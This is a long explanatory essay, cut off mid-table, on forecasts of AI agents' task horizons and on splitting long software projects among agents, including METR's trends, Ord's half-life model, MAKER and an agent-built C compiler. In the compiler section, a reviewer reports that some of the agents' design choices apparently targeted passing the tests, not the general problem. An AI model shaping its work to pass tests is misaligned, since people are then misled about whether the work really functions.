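A straight line on a logarithmic chart implies that the step from one-year tasks to two-year tasks is as hard as the step from one hour to two. Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster at the AI Futures Project, objected to this when METR published its results. He thought it made no sense that an AI could almost always succeed at tasks that take a professional ten years, yet need another four doublings to do tasks that take 160 years. He argued that if an AI can do tasks only up to some length, it must lack a skill that only longer tasks need, and at some point there are no such skills left to learn.

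The software engineer Steve Newman quotes a more specific version from an unpublished forecast he had reviewed, in *A Project Is Not a Bundle of Tasks*, an autumn 2025 essay in Second Thoughts. In the forecast, the skills are splitting up tasks, planning, and noticing and correcting mistakes, and an agent that has them can handle longer and longer tasks by using them repeatedly. This is partly a claim about splitting, since an agent that divides its own work well enough would have no obvious limit on how long its projects could be.

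Kokotajlo suggested that each doubling might take 10% less time than the one before. If the first takes D months, n doublings then take

10 · D · (1 − 0.9ⁿ) months.

With D at seven months, infinitely many doublings fit into 70 months, so the horizon becomes unlimited by then. The effect on month-long projects is small, since going from 16 to 167 hours takes 21 months instead of 24. The steepening matters mainly for projects hundreds or thousands of times longer than anything agents can do.

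METR's data did not establish the 10% figure. Kwa thought the reasoning was broadly right but considered a forecast based on it too speculative for an academic paper, since one could just as well assume 20%, which would cut the 70 months to 35. The refit by Nguyen and Fithian also gives the argument little support. In it, tasks longer than half an hour kept getting harder for agents as they got longer, so if length eventually stops mattering, it does so only for tasks longer than the ones METR had.

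The failures that Kwa and colleagues examined support the argument in part. In 12 of its 31 unsuccessful runs, a late-2023 version of GPT-4 kept repeating an action that had already failed. OpenAI's later o1 model did this in 2 of 32. But poor planning or choice of tools caused 6 of o1's failures and 4 of GPT-4's, and o1 gave up too early twice as often. The comparison is rough because o1 was failing at harder tasks. Still, agents had clearly become better at recovering from mistakes, and the sample shows no such improvement in planning.

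Under questioning, Kokotajlo conceded that skills usually improve gradually. He also distinguished two meanings of the horizon. If it is the longest task on which an AI matches human professionals, an AI that matches them at everything has an infinite horizon, and the curve has to steepen to get there. If it is the longest task an AI can do at all, which is closer to what METR measures, the curve could rise steadily forever. He ended up relying less on how the horizon is defined and more on the intuition that getting from one hour to ten hours is harder than getting from one year to ten years.

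His example of a 160-year task is also longer than any one person has ever worked. Projects of that size exist only because many people shared the work, so at the far end of METR's scale, a task's length already indicates how well people can divide it.

### Writely and Scalyr

Newman rejects the idea that the same skills are enough for projects of every size. When he finishes one part of a large project, he also understands the problem slightly better, and he may have learned something about the existing code or found a handy way to test it. Some of what he learns is minor on its own, but months later it might combine with 20 other small lessons and make him rethink his whole approach. If a separate agent does the part and then loses its memory, the project gets only the code. Naur made much the same point in 1985 when he called the programmers' understanding the real product of their work.

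Newman compared two products he had helped to build. In 2005, he and two friends spent about four months, or roughly one person-year in total, on the first version of Writely, which later became Google Docs. Newman wrote the server, Claudia Carpenter the toolbar and other controls, and Sam Schillace the web page that connected everything. Some of the work was technically hard, such as merging changes from several people editing one document. But they could keep the whole system in their heads, and they dealt with problems as they came up without worrying about the long term.

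Scalyr, which Newman founded in 2011, took dozens of engineers ten years, or about 100 person-years. It searched huge volumes of log data for the causes of faults in web applications and ran on thousands of servers. Fixing faults one at a time would have overwhelmed the team, so the engineers had to spot patterns in a month of incidents and find one safe change that would prevent a whole category. Small changes to the code could slow everything down, and to find out why, the engineers had to know which few measurements to record. When the largest customer left, the company spent months deciding that its real advantage was fast, cheap processing, then several years rebuilding the system around that.

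Newman said he could not have done this in 2005. He learned how on large projects at Google and at Scalyr itself, and some habits that served him well on Writely would have got in the way. He expected agents to face the same problem, because each size of project demands skills that smaller ones don't teach. He thought current AI lacked some of these skills, including picking out the relevant details from a lot of information, continuing to learn on the job, and noticing flaws in its own way of working.

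This is a good argument against a sudden jump from month-long projects to projects of any size, but it applies much less to month-long projects themselves. Writely was about 12 times as large as a month-long project, and Newman describes it as work that needed little planning. Three people divided it into a server, a set of controls and a page, and wrote the parts in parallel. All three knew the whole system, which a subagent doesn't, but the example suggests that structure isn't what makes a project this small hard to split.

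Newman didn't think software engineering would be fully automated until AI could lead projects of 100 person-years, or 200,000 hours at 2,000 hours a year. Starting from a two-hour horizon, he counted about 16 doublings, which at seven months each take a little over nine years and end around the beginning of 2035. He added a few years for getting from a 50% success rate to full competence, which gave the late 2030s. With doublings every four months, he got the early 2030s. If the first doubling took seven months and each one after it took 10% less time than the last, as in Kokotajlo's forecast, the same 16 doublings would take less than five years. The two men's disagreement therefore changes the forecast for projects of this size by at least four years.

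The choice of 200,000 hours is the weakest step. No engineer at Scalyr worked that long. The company split the project among people who each stayed for some years and kept learning while they were there. If three years with the system, or 6,000 hours, is enough to learn what a senior engineer needs to know, the target is five doublings closer and Newman's date is almost three years earlier. Cotra later went much further and suggested that most large software projects are collections of tasks that each take a few weeks.

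### The context in an email

Epoch AI, an institute that studies trends in AI, had raised a related problem in spring 2025. Most emails take less than an hour to write, and agents supposedly had horizons of about an hour, yet people were still writing their own emails. Part of the explanation was that METR's horizons were for software tasks completed with a 50% success rate. The rest was that real tasks come bundled with others and are hard to separate from them.

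The Epoch author listed what an AI would need to know to answer some emails he had received. To reply about a possible job, it would need to know his schedule and whether he wanted the job. It would need to know what was said in an earlier conversation to follow up on it, and what working at Epoch is like to advise someone about working there. Writing the replies is easier than supplying this information, which might require people to record many of their conversations and so create privacy problems.

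Epoch called the extreme version of this argument absurd. In that version, an AI that can do every one-second task could in principle do any job, because any job consists of seconds. Epoch gave two reasons for rejecting it. As the pieces get smaller, each depends more on information from the others. It also becomes harder to tell which piece caused the final success or failure, and therefore what to fix.

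The email example applies only partly to software. What the customer wants, or why the company dropped a feature last year, may exist only in people's heads, and an agent will miss it just as it would in an email. But an agent can find out what a program currently does by reading and running the code. The problem Epoch describes should therefore be greatest at the start and end of a project, where the work depends most on the people it is for, and smaller in the middle.

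Even personal preferences may be easier to write down than Epoch expected. In an April 2026 podcast interview, Cognitive Revolution's *Vibe-Coding an Attention Firewall, w/ Steve Newman, creator of The Curve*, Newman described a tool that shows him only the messages he needs to see promptly. It gives each message to a language model along with about a page of rules, which he built up by adding an exception whenever the model got one wrong. Those rules were enough to sort his messages. He had not tried to have an AI answer them, which seemed daunting and raised security worries, so it remained unclear whether written rules would be enough for that.

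### Whether notes can keep the learning

Newman's objection to splitting is strongest if an agent's memory disappears completely, but much of what he says a programmer learns could survive as text. An agent can record a fact about the code in a sentence, and it can turn a way of testing the code into a script that the next agent runs.

Within weeks of his essay, Newman was writing about programmers who worked like this. *Hyperproductivity* (Newman, 2025) described a set of tools by the entrepreneur Jesse Vincent that breaks each project into tasks an agent can manage. Vincent instructs the agent to keep a journal of technical insights, failed approaches and the user's preferences. Methods that work become written "skills" for later sessions. To check a new skill, the system makes up a task the skill should help with, confirms that an agent fails without the skill, and tests whether an agent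 succeeds with it.

That check tests the point in dispute on a small scale, because the agent being tested has only the text. When the agent passes, something learned in one session has helped in another. But these skills are mostly general methods, such as how to find the cause of a fault, and a project's own history may be harder to pass on. Newman also noted that, as far as he knew, all the teams working this way had small, new projects. The largest project that one Microsoft team had reported was its own toolkit.

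A programmer who knows what the result should look like can sometimes write down nearly everything an agent needs. In Second Thoughts' *45 Thoughts About Agents*, from February 2026, Newman recalled spending half an hour on a detailed prompt for work that would have taken him a day or more to code. The agent got everything right on the first attempt. If every day of a month-long project went like this, its 21 working days would take only about ten hours of writing prompts. Newman called the case extreme, and the person writing the prompts would still have to know the project well.

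In *Do you know how it should work?*, Ball described where an agent's knowledge can come from. The code may contain it as tests or conventions, or the model may have learned it in training. Anything else has to go into the prompt. A new feature might fit into the code in 15 different ways, and if nothing in the code or the training shows that 14 of them are bad, the agent can't know. A prompt can't supply the missing knowledge if the programmer can't explain the problem either, which is common with obscure bugs.

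People were already passing plans from one agent to the next by hand when work outgrew a context window. This Week in Agents' *Managing Tasks and Reviewing Code* (2026) described the routine in February: they wrote the plan to a file, had an agent complete one task, deleted that task from the file, and started a fresh agent on the next. This worked but was tedious. Deleting finished tasks keeps the file short but also loses the record of how they went, unless somebody keeps it elsewhere.

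The small nudges are the hardest to save, because a worker writes down what already seems important, and a nudge doesn't yet. An agent could log every minor surprise, and a later agent could search the log for patterns, much as Scalyr's engineers did with a month of incidents. Newman counted that kind of pattern-spotting among the skills that took years to acquire. So notes answer most of his list, but an agent would still have to recognise when the recorded surprises add up to a reason to change the design.

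### Newman's doubts since

Newman has become less sure of his argument but has not withdrawn it. In November 2025, he wrote that his confidence was "shaken, but not yet broken". By February, he thought that Anthropic's Opus 4.5, released that November, had probably caused a phase change. He was building large personal tools without editing or even looking at the code, though he still supplied the high-level design himself. He expected agent memory to remain unfinished for years and thought that developing it fully might be as big a project as developing language models had been.

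In the April interview, he said it was "getting a little harder to maintain the courage of my convictions". He had heard from people running software companies that one person with agents now did work that used to take a team. He still believed that an AI with the full depth and range of human expertise was a long way off, but that might now mean only five years, or 2031. Half a year earlier, he had put automated software engineering, which seems a narrower goal, in the late 2030s.

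His most telling example was a project that followed Scalyr's sale in 2021. His team had to replace the data engine underneath the buyer's main product while customers were using it. One team knew the new engine, the other knew the old product, and nobody understood the whole system. As of April 2026, Newman would not have let agents write the replacement unchecked, though he wondered whether he might in a year or two. But he would gladly have given them a hundred questions about the data and had them write a hundred tools, produce a hundred reports and condense the results. A mistake in that analysis could mislead the engineers but couldn't bring down the product.

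This is a change from the 2025 essay, which treated understanding as something a project loses when someone divides it among agents. In the interview, Newman would divide the work of gathering that understanding among agents and have a person judge their answers.

### How the forecasts have fared

Horizons have grown much faster than the seven-month trend. In its January 2026 revision, METR estimated horizons of 121 minutes for o3 and 320 minutes for Opus 4.5. Starting from o3, doubling every seven months would give about five and a half hours by February 2026, when Anthropic released Opus 4.6, and doubling every four months would give about 11 hours. METR's estimate for Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours. The confidence interval was just wide enough to include the seven-month trend, but the one-week horizon reported for GPT-6 Astra in autumn 2026 is about a year ahead of that trend. If the recent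 pace continues, horizons will reach one month in mid-2027, as in the faster of the 2025 paper's two cases.

It's less clear that each doubling is quicker than the last, which is what Kokotajlo meant by a steepening trend, because the trend could have switched just once to a faster rate. *METR Time Horizons*, an analysis from early 2026, found doublings about every three and a half months in 2024 and 2025. It attributed much of the speed-up to reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from the outcomes of its own attempts. Companies were rapidly increasing their spending on it from a low base. The analysis predicted a slowdown in 2026 or 2027, once there was less room for such increases. Reports of GPT-6 Astra don't show a slowdown yet, with doublings still at about 3.6 months.

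Forecasts that the trend would steepen were less accurate at higher success rates. In August 2025, *tdko's shortform* compared GPT-5 with the steepening curve from AI 2027, a scenario by Kokotajlo and others. The curve put the 80% horizon at four hours by the end of 2025, and GPT-5's was 25 minutes. By February 2026, Opus 4.6 had reached only a little over an hour.

Overall, the forecasters still moved towards earlier dates. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) brought Kokotajlo's median date for an "automated coder" forward from late 2029 to mid-2028. An automated coder is an AI that a leading AI company would lay off its human programmers to keep. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* predicted horizons of years to decades by the end of 2026 on software tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas.

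By summer 2026, the AI Futures Project estimated that events were moving at 70 to 90% of the speed in AI 2027. It had also stopped relying mainly on time horizons. Nobody could say what horizon an automated coder needs, or whether any finite one would be enough, and different views on how the trend steepens led to vastly different dates. The group now gave most weight to how much AI speeds up programmers at the leading companies. That measure already includes any splitting those programmers do, so the forecast doesn't require knowing how far a project can be divided. Kokotajlo estimated the speed-up at 2 times, with the part above 1 doubling every five months, and assumed that an automated coder corresponds to 20 times. The part above 1 must then grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and leads to spring 2028.

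## 2025: What checking and retrying do to the odds on a long chain of steps

Splitting a month-long project into ten pieces gives an agent ten chances to fail if one bad piece ruins the project. But it also lets someone check each piece and have the agent redo the bad ones. A simple model by Toby Ord of the University of Oxford shows how much these checks matter, and experiments since 2025 have tested some of its assumptions.

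### A half-life for agents

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent is equally likely to fail in every minute of a task, counted in the minutes a human would need. Its success rate then decays like a radioactive substance:

P(success) = 2^(−t/h).

Here t is the time the task takes a human, and the 50% horizon h is the agent's half-life. Doubling a task's length squares the chance of success. An agent with a 16-hour horizon completes half of 16-hour tasks, a quarter of 32-hour tasks, and about 0.1% of 160-hour projects.

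Ord explained this by treating a long task as a series of subtasks, where failing any one fails the whole task and agents rarely recover from earlier mistakes. This would explain why an agent that can do one day's work may fail at two. If it has a 50% chance of completing each day's work, it has only a 25% chance of completing both days'.

METR's logistic curve falls more slowly. It gives the chance of success as 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β), where t is the length of the task and h is the agent's 50% horizon. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizons of 59 minutes at 50% success and 15 minutes at 80% imply a β of about 1. With that slope, the agent with a 16-hour horizon would finish a 160-hour project about 9% of the time. With the β of 0.6 estimated for Opus 4.6, it would finish about 20% of the time. Ord thought the two curves fitted METR's data about equally well and preferred his own because it was simpler.

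Hamilton (2026) refitted the data with a Weibull curve, 2^(−(t/h)^k), which allows the failure rate to change during a task. At k = 1 the curve matches Ord's constant-rate model, and below 1 the failure rate falls as the task goes on. Hamilton found k below 1 for every AI model, between 0.6 and 0.9 for the leading ones, and about 0.37 for humans. Ord then conceded in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026) that the rate was probably not constant. With k = 0.6, the 160-hour project succeeds about 6% of the time.

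However, a falling curve doesn't prove that agents become safer as they work. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) showed that a mixture of tasks with different constant failure rates can produce the same curve. Suppose an agent has a half-life of 4 hours on half of all tasks and 64 hours on the rest. It then succeeds on 45% of 16-hour tasks and 9% of 160-hour ones. A single half-life that matched the 16-hour result would predict only 0.04% at 160 hours. The mixture does better because nearly all the successes on long tasks come from the easier half.

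### Ten pieces and a perfect check

Now suppose that somebody cuts the 160-hour project into ten pieces of 16 hours, and that a perfect check follows each piece. The agent has a 50% chance on each attempt and may try up to seven times. It fails all seven with probability 1/128, so the chance of completing all ten pieces is

(1 − 1/128)^10 ≈ 92%.

An agent that checks and retries each piece needs about two tries per piece on average, or roughly 320 hours of attempted work for a 160-hour project. A failed try loses only the work on the current piece, as in Herbert Simon's story of the watchmakers.

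The improvement comes entirely from the checks. Without them, splitting the project into ten pieces at 50% each brings the chance of finishing it back to 0.1%. If failure rates fall during a task, splitting without checks is worse than leaving the project whole, because each new agent starts at the high early rate. The forum post *on economics of a s i agents* concludes from this that splitting a long plan among agents is strictly worse than letting one agent retry, but that doesn't follow if someone can check the pieces. At a 6% success rate, one agent retrying the whole project needs about 16 attempts, or 2,500 hours of work, compared with 320 hours for the checked pieces.

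Checks also add cost. *Harnessing LLMs as Agents* (2026) gives the expected cost of retrying each step until a perfect check accepts it as n(1 + c) / (1 − ε), where n is the number of steps, ε is the error rate per attempt, and c is the cost of a check relative to an attempt. If half of attempts fail and each check costs a quarter as much as an attempt, the ten pieces cost as much as 25 attempts.

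### A check that misses one bad piece in ten

Real checks let some mistakes through. Suppose the check accepts every good piece but also 10% of bad ones. If 50 of 100 attempts are good, the check accepts those 50 and 5 bad ones, and rejects the other 45. About 9% of the accepted pieces are bad, so the chance that ten accepted pieces are all good is (10/11)^10, or 39%.

| Bad pieces the check accepts | Faulty share of accepted pieces | Chance that all ten are sound |
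|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 91% |
| 5% | 5% | 61% |
| 10% | 9% | 39% |
| 20% | 17% | 16% |
| 50% | 33% | 2% |

More tries don't raise these figures, because the figures apply once the check has accepted all ten pieces. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) proves more generally that with few attempts, an imperfect check works almost as well as a perfect one, but with many attempts, the success rate levels off at a limit set by the check.

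Smaller pieces help only up to a point. In Ord's model, as the pieces become very short, the chance that the whole project is sound approaches 2^(−a·t/h), where a is the share of bad pieces that the check misses. A check that misses one bad piece in ten makes the half-life at most ten times as long. For the 16-hour agent, that is a half-life of at most 160 hours and at most a 50% chance on the project, however finely it is split. Halving the share of mistakes that the check misses raises this limit as much as doubling the agent's horizon.

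### What the sums leave out

These calculations assume that each retry is independent of earlier attempts. Nguyen and Fithian observed that in METR's data, repeated runs of the same agent on the same task all had the same result 83% of the time, compared with about 60% if the runs had been independent. If an agent always failed on a third of the pieces, as GPT-5 did on tasks near its horizon, even unlimited retries with a perfect check would complete only (2/3)^10, or 1.7%, of ten-piece projects. Somebody would have to find another way to split those pieces, or give them to another model or a person.

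Retries on an impossible piece also make an imperfect check more dangerous. *Bounded Loops* (2026) points out that a bad piece needs to get past the check only once. If the check misses one bad version in ten and the agent submits seven, at least one gets through 52% of the time. The paper also warns against treating the checks on different pieces as independent, because a defect that gets through early becomes part of the input to later pieces.

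Even perfect checks of every piece can miss a fault in the plan. *Think Big, Search Small* (2026) describes a search system that had to find an earl's paternal grandmother. The small model that planned the search first asked for his mother instead of his father. Another model correctly identified the mother, and every later search gave a correct answer to the wrong question, so a check on each result would have found nothing wrong.

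The calculations also depend on ten correct pieces combining into a working program. *Right-Sizing LLM-Agent Decomposition in VAT Determination* (2026) tested several ways of dividing value-added tax determination among agents. The undivided version made 49 errors, two moderate divisions made 34 each, and the finest made 46. In the finest division, 39 of the 46 errors first appeared in the last step, where an agent reconciled the others' results. This was a pilot study on tax rules, but it shows how splitting work can move errors into the step that combines the results instead of removing them.

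### A million steps without an error

The most impressive demonstration of splitting uses the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 2^20 − 1, or 1,048,575, moves. Leading models working alone had usually failed beyond five or six disks.

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) describes MAKER, a system that solved the 20-disk puzzle with a small OpenAI model, gpt-4.1-mini. MAKER makes several separate calls to the model for each move. Each call contains the general strategy, the previous move and the current position of the disks, and the model returns the next move and the resulting position. MAKER discards answers that are too long or wrongly formatted, since these suggest faulty reasoning.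 It collects answers until one has come up three more times than any other.

This voting replaces the check. If the model is right with probability p and all its wrong answers agree, the right answer gets k votes ahead first with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k).

For p = 99.9% and k = 3, the vote picks a wrong move about once in a billion moves. Without voting, the same model would make about a thousand mistakes in the full puzzle. MAKER made no mistakes, although one move took 18 rounds of voting. The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so by the same formula even far longer puzzles should be affordable to run.

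This is an easy case for splitting because the prompt already contains a procedure that solves the puzzle. Nobody has to decide what the pieces are, and the positions of the 20 disks are all the information the next call needs. Each move has one right answer, so the system can count identical votes, whereas two correct versions of a program function rarely have the same text. The pieces also don't need to be integrated, because the solution is just the list of moves. Meyerson and colleagues distinguish insight (finding a strategy) from execution, and they tested only execution. They had promising early results on multiplying large numbers with a version in which the system also divides the problem.

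Voting also works poorly when mistakes are concentrated on a few steps. *LEAD* (Pushkin and Abbé, 2026) tested one-step calls with the same kind of voting on Checkers Jumping, a puzzle in which two rows of pieces swap places by sliding and jumping. OpenAI's o4-mini solved it 76% of the time with 11 pieces on each side, 16% with 12, and never with 13, which takes only 195 moves. On a few hard moves, the model was wrong more than half the time, and voting makes errors on such moves more likely. If the right answer has a 40% chance and the wrong answers agree, requiring a three-vote lead reduces the chance of choosing the right one to 23%.

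Pushkin and Abbé addressed this by giving the model a larger part of the task at hard moves. When the votes on a move disagreed, the model worked out eight moves ahead, and the system combined forecasts from the current and previous positions. This raised the success rate with 13 pieces from zero to 76%. The hard moves also differed between models, so asking a second model may help more than asking the same one again.

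### Errors that feed on earlier errors

Ord's model assumes that a mistake ends the attempt. In practice, an agent often carries on, and its mistakes can cause others. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) studied this with a task that needs no planning. They gave each model a dictionary that pairs five-letter words with numbers, then showed it one word at a time and asked it to keep a running total of the matching numbers. Nearly all the models got the first turn right almost every time. But even for the best of them, the 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 answering without reasoning first, the chance of an error-free run had fallen below 50% by turn 15. At a constant 99% accuracy per turn, it would not have fallen that low until turn 69.

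To find out why accuracy fell, Sinha and colleagues replaced the models' earlier answers with made-up ones, varied the share that were wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. The more wrong answers the history contained, the more often the models erred. Very large models remained accurate after a long history of correct answers, but they too made more errors when the history contained mistakes.

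Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering were unaffected by earlier mistakes, even when every earlier answer was wrong. For models that didn't reason, removing most of the history, as a fresh session does, improved accuracy. Asking models to recheck their work had mixed results, partly because they made new mistakes while rechecking. Most current agents reason before they act, so this form of the problem probably matters less than it did in 2025. But longer tasks can still make reasoning models less accurate. In four experiments with two open reasoning models, Zhao doubled the number of steps in a task, and accuracy on the steps that both versions shared fell each time.

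A fresh session removes an agent's earlier mistakes from the conversation but leaves them in the code. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, Cuadron and Gupta (2026) measured the effect with ten agents on 280 chains of 20 coding requests from the histories of 140 Python projects. Each agent started a fresh session for every request and worked on the code left by the previous session. Hidden tests scored every result, but the agents never saw the scores.

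On average, the agents completed 95% of requests taken one at a time. If failures were independent, 36% of the chains (0.95^20) would have had no failures, close to the 39% that Cuadron and Gupta observed. The agents completed 51% of chains, counting those that went wrong somewhere but passed every test at the end. Requests on broken code failed about twice as often as requests on working code. When tests had confirmed all the earlier work, agents did almost as well on their own code as on the human developers', so the assumption of independent failures roughly holds for verified pieces.

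The agents were poor at checking one another's work. When asked whether a piece of code was correct, they were right 53% of the time. The lenient reviewers accepted 77 to 95% of the wrong code, and the strict ones rejected 41 to 58% of the correct code. An agent that gets each piece right 95% of the time has a 36% chance of getting 20 pieces right. A reviewer that accepts all the correct pieces and 80% of the wrong ones, and sends the rest back to be redone, raises that chance only to 44%.

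Outside checks did better. After each failed request, Cuadron and Gupta told the agent only that verification had failed and let it try one repair. This raised the average share of completed chains from 51% to 59%. Further rejections helped less. In a test with two of the models, one round repaired about 30% of the mistakes and eight rounds repaired 54 to 59%, whereas eight independent tries, each with a 30% chance of success, would have repaired 94%. Telling the agent once which tests had failed worked about as well as rejecting its work three times without explanation, so a good check should identify what is wrong. Many of the projects were small, and a request in these chains is probably much easier than a two-day piece of a month-long project.

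### Five reasons why long tasks are harder

Random failure is only one possible reason why agents do worse on long tasks. Lawrence Chan, who worked with Kwa and colleagues on the time-horizon paper, set out five hypotheses. Splitting tasks would help much more under some of these hypotheses than under others.

| Long tasks are harder because they... | Would splitting cure this? |
|---|---|
| are less well defined and need judgment or taste | No. Whoever plans the project still needs the judgment |
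| need more specialised expertise | Mostly not, though a specialist could do the difficult pieces |
| have more steps at which an agent can fail by chance | Yes, if good checks follow the pieces |
| take models beyond the lengths they trained on, or fill the context with their own errors | Largely, but errors in the code remain |
| require managing time and other resources | No. The orchestrator has to do it |

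Chan thought that chance failures were definitely part of the explanation, but warned against assuming that the number of steps an agent takes is proportional to the time a human would need. A simple version of the hypothesis also can't explain why the same model has different time horizons in different fields. He thought missing expertise was unlikely to explain METR's results, because models seem to know a lot about the relevant subjects, but that it might matter more for large projects in general.

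He thought people often neglected resource management. An agent can write a short function without much planning, but in an eight-hour machine-learning experiment it has to decide how to divide its remaining time and computing power. Models are bad at judging how long their work takes, and they often persist with a failing approach. An orchestrator can stop a worker that has spent too long on one piece, provided it is better than the worker at judging when to stop.

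Judgment is probably the hardest of the five to get around in a month-long project. Chan says such work often involves talking to the people who want the software, or writing code with qualities that a program can't easily test, such as being easy to maintain. Splitting works best when a check can separate good pieces from bad ones, and there may be no such check for these qualities.

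## Early 2026: Whole programs written by teams of agents

In early 2026, the coding company Cursor and a researcher at Anthropic each had a team of agents write a large program from scratch. The agents chose many of the pieces of work themselves, so the experiments tested both how well agents can split work and how well they can carry it out. Half a year earlier, two companies that build agents had doubted that several agents could share coding work.

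### The builders' dispute of 2025

Yan (2025) of Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, argued in *Don't Build Multi-Agents* that software written by several agents at once is fragile because every action involves unstated decisions. Suppose an orchestrator has to clone Flappy Bird, a game in which the player steers a bird between green pipes, and asks one subagent for the moving background and another for the bird. The first might draw scenery that belongs in Super Mario Bros., and the second might make a bird that moves wrongly. Giving both subagents the full original request makes such misunderstandings less likely, but the bird and the background may still clash in style because neither subagent can see the other's work.

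Conway's argument about communication covers the interfaces between parts, which an orchestrator can specify in its briefs. Yan's objection is harder to answer because it also covers choices that don't look like interfaces, such as a visual style or the handling of a rare case, and an orchestrator can't foresee them all. When people's choices conflict, they can talk it through, which Yan thought agents couldn't yet do reliably. He recommended a single agent working in one continuous conversation. For very long jobs, a second model could condense the history into the main events and decisions.

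Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system*, published a day later, described a team of agents that worked well at finding information. A lead agent with subagents did 90.2% better than a single agent on the company's own research tests. One task was to find the board members of every information-technology company in the S&P 500, which is easy to split because each company is a separate search. Some of the gain probably came from doing more work. Teams used about 15 times as many tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) as an ordinary chat, and single agents used about 4 times as many. Anthropic thought most coding had fewer truly parallel tasks than research, and that agents were not yet good at coordinating with one another.

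The two companies disagreed less than their titles suggest. Both were comfortable with subagents that only look things up, and both doubted that agents could write code in parallel.

### Sixteen agents and a C compiler

*Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* (Carlini, February 2026) describes how 16 agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a C compiler, a program that translates C code into processor instructions, in two weeks. Carlini wanted it to compile the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system. The agents wrote the compiler in Rust, with no internet access, and could use only Rust's standard library.

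There was no orchestrator. Each agent had its own copy of the code and the same prompt, which told it to break the problem into small pieces, keep track of its work and decide what to do next. To claim a task, an agent put a small text file named after the task, such as "parse_if_statement", into a shared folder. If two agents claimed the same task, the version-control program Git forced the second to choose another. When an agent finished its task, it merged the other agents' changes into its copy, uploaded the result and deleted its claim. A script then started a fresh session. The agents' changes often conflicted, but the agents could usually resolve the conflicts themselves.

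The project took nearly 2,000 sessions and cost just under $20,000, or about $10 per session. Even if all 16 agents had worked around the clock, the average session would have lasted less than three hours. Carlini told the agents to keep detailed descriptions of the code and up-to-date progress notes for later sessions. Agents stuck on a bug often kept a list of failed approaches.

Carlini put most of his own effort into tests and feedback. He wrote that an agent will solve whatever problem the tests define, so a faulty test leads it to solve the wrong one. He collected existing compiler test suites, wrote scripts that tried the new compiler on open-source programs, and added tests whenever he saw the agents make a new kind of mistake. Near the end, new features often broke old ones, so he set up automatic checks to block such changes.

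Carlini also had to adapt the tests to agents. The tests printed only a few lines, to save space in the context window. Agents have little sense of time and would run tests for hours, so he added a fast option that ran a random 1% or 10% of them. Each agent always got the same sample, which let it notice when it had broken something. The samples differed between agents, so together they covered all the tests.

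### When every agent hits the same bug

While many separate tests were failing, the work was easy to split because each agent could pick a different one. Once the compiler passed 99% of the tests, each agent tried to get a different open-source program to compile. The method stopped working when they started on the Linux kernel. All 16 agents ran into the same bug, fixed it, and overwrote one another's fixes, so they were no more useful than one agent.

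This was the kind of debugging that METR gives as an example of a truly long task. Carlini found a way to split it using GCC, a long-established free compiler. A new test script used GCC to compile most of the kernel's files, chosen at random, and the new compiler to compile the rest. If the resulting kernel worked, the fault wasn't in the files the new compiler had compiled. If it failed, the agent could switch some of those files back to GCC and try again, which narrowed the search. With one bad file among 1,000, halving the number of suspect files each time takes about ten attempts.

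Each agent now had different files and so found different bugs. Some bugs appeared only when the new compiler had compiled both files of a particular pair, and finding those pairs took an extra search.

So a task that looked indivisible could be split up without any change in the agents. But a person found the method, and it relied on an existing compiler that could stand in for the new one, file by file. Programmers extending an old program can sometimes use its last working version in this way, but a new kind of program has no existing version to substitute.

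### What compiler experts made of it

The finished compiler had about 100,000 lines of code. It could build Linux for three families of processors, as well as several databases and the game Doom. For one early stage of starting Linux on x86 processors, it had to call GCC, because its own code for that stage exceeded 60 kilobytes and the limit was 32. Its assembler and linker, which turn a compiler's output into a finished program, were still buggy. The programs it produced ran less efficiently than those GCC produced with all optimisations switched off. Carlini tried hard to fix several of these limitations, but new features and bug fixes frequently broke things that had worked.

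Lattner (2026), who created LLVM, a widely used set of compiler components, reviewed the code in *The Claude C Compiler*. He called it a competent textbook implementation, like something a strong team of undergraduates might build early in a project, and saw nothing new in its design. The first major change to the code had laid out the basic architecture. That probably spared the later agents many of the clashes Yan had warned about, since they were all filling in a standard design the model already knew.

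Lattner also thought that several design choices were meant to pass the tests rather than solve the general problem, and he expected the compiler to do poorly on other programs. Regehr (2026), whose research group makes tools that test compilers with random programs, tested this prediction. In an earlier trial with two of these tools, the compiler had mistranslated 14 of 101 programs from one and 5 of 101 from the other. Regehr reduced each failing program he found to a few lines and gave it to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, which had GCC and LLVM for comparison. After 11 fixes, he found no more mistranslations in about 200,000 random programs from each tool.

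Codex could fix the remaining errors one at a time, so the architecture was sounder than Lattner had feared, at least for the part of C that the two tools cover. Regehr still thought the bugs were basic ones that he would expect from somebody who hadn't read the C standard closely, and that by professional standards the compiler wasn't even a useful prototype.

The tests couldn't catch some faults. Shape of Code's *Investigating an LLM generated C compiler* (2026) found the code surprisingly well organised, but the compiler accepted many programs it should have rejected, such as ones that declare the same variable twice in the same scope. Tests made up only of valid programs don't reveal this fault. The compiler also contained code for an optimisation that avoids computing the same expression twice, but in a few trials the optimisation didn't happen. The compiled programs still gave the right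 answers, only more slowly, so a test of their output would have passed.

For a person, this would have been much more than a month's work. Regehr thought many programmers couldn't write such a capable compiler in six months. He quoted a researcher who had expected to spend two weeks on the part of a compiler that reads C and was still fixing bugs a year later. Six months is about 1,000 hours, more than 80 times METR's estimate of Opus 4.6's 50% horizon. The agents, working in sessions of less than three hours, therefore wrote a program far beyond what the model could be expected to write in one go, though they had excellent tests and a finished compiler to compare against.

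### Cursor's browser

Cursor makes a code editor with built-in AI. Its experiment began as a side project of the engineer Wilson Lin, who wanted agents to build a web browser. In *Towards self-driving codebases*, Lin described the designs he tried, most of which failed.

| Design | What went wrong |
|---|---|
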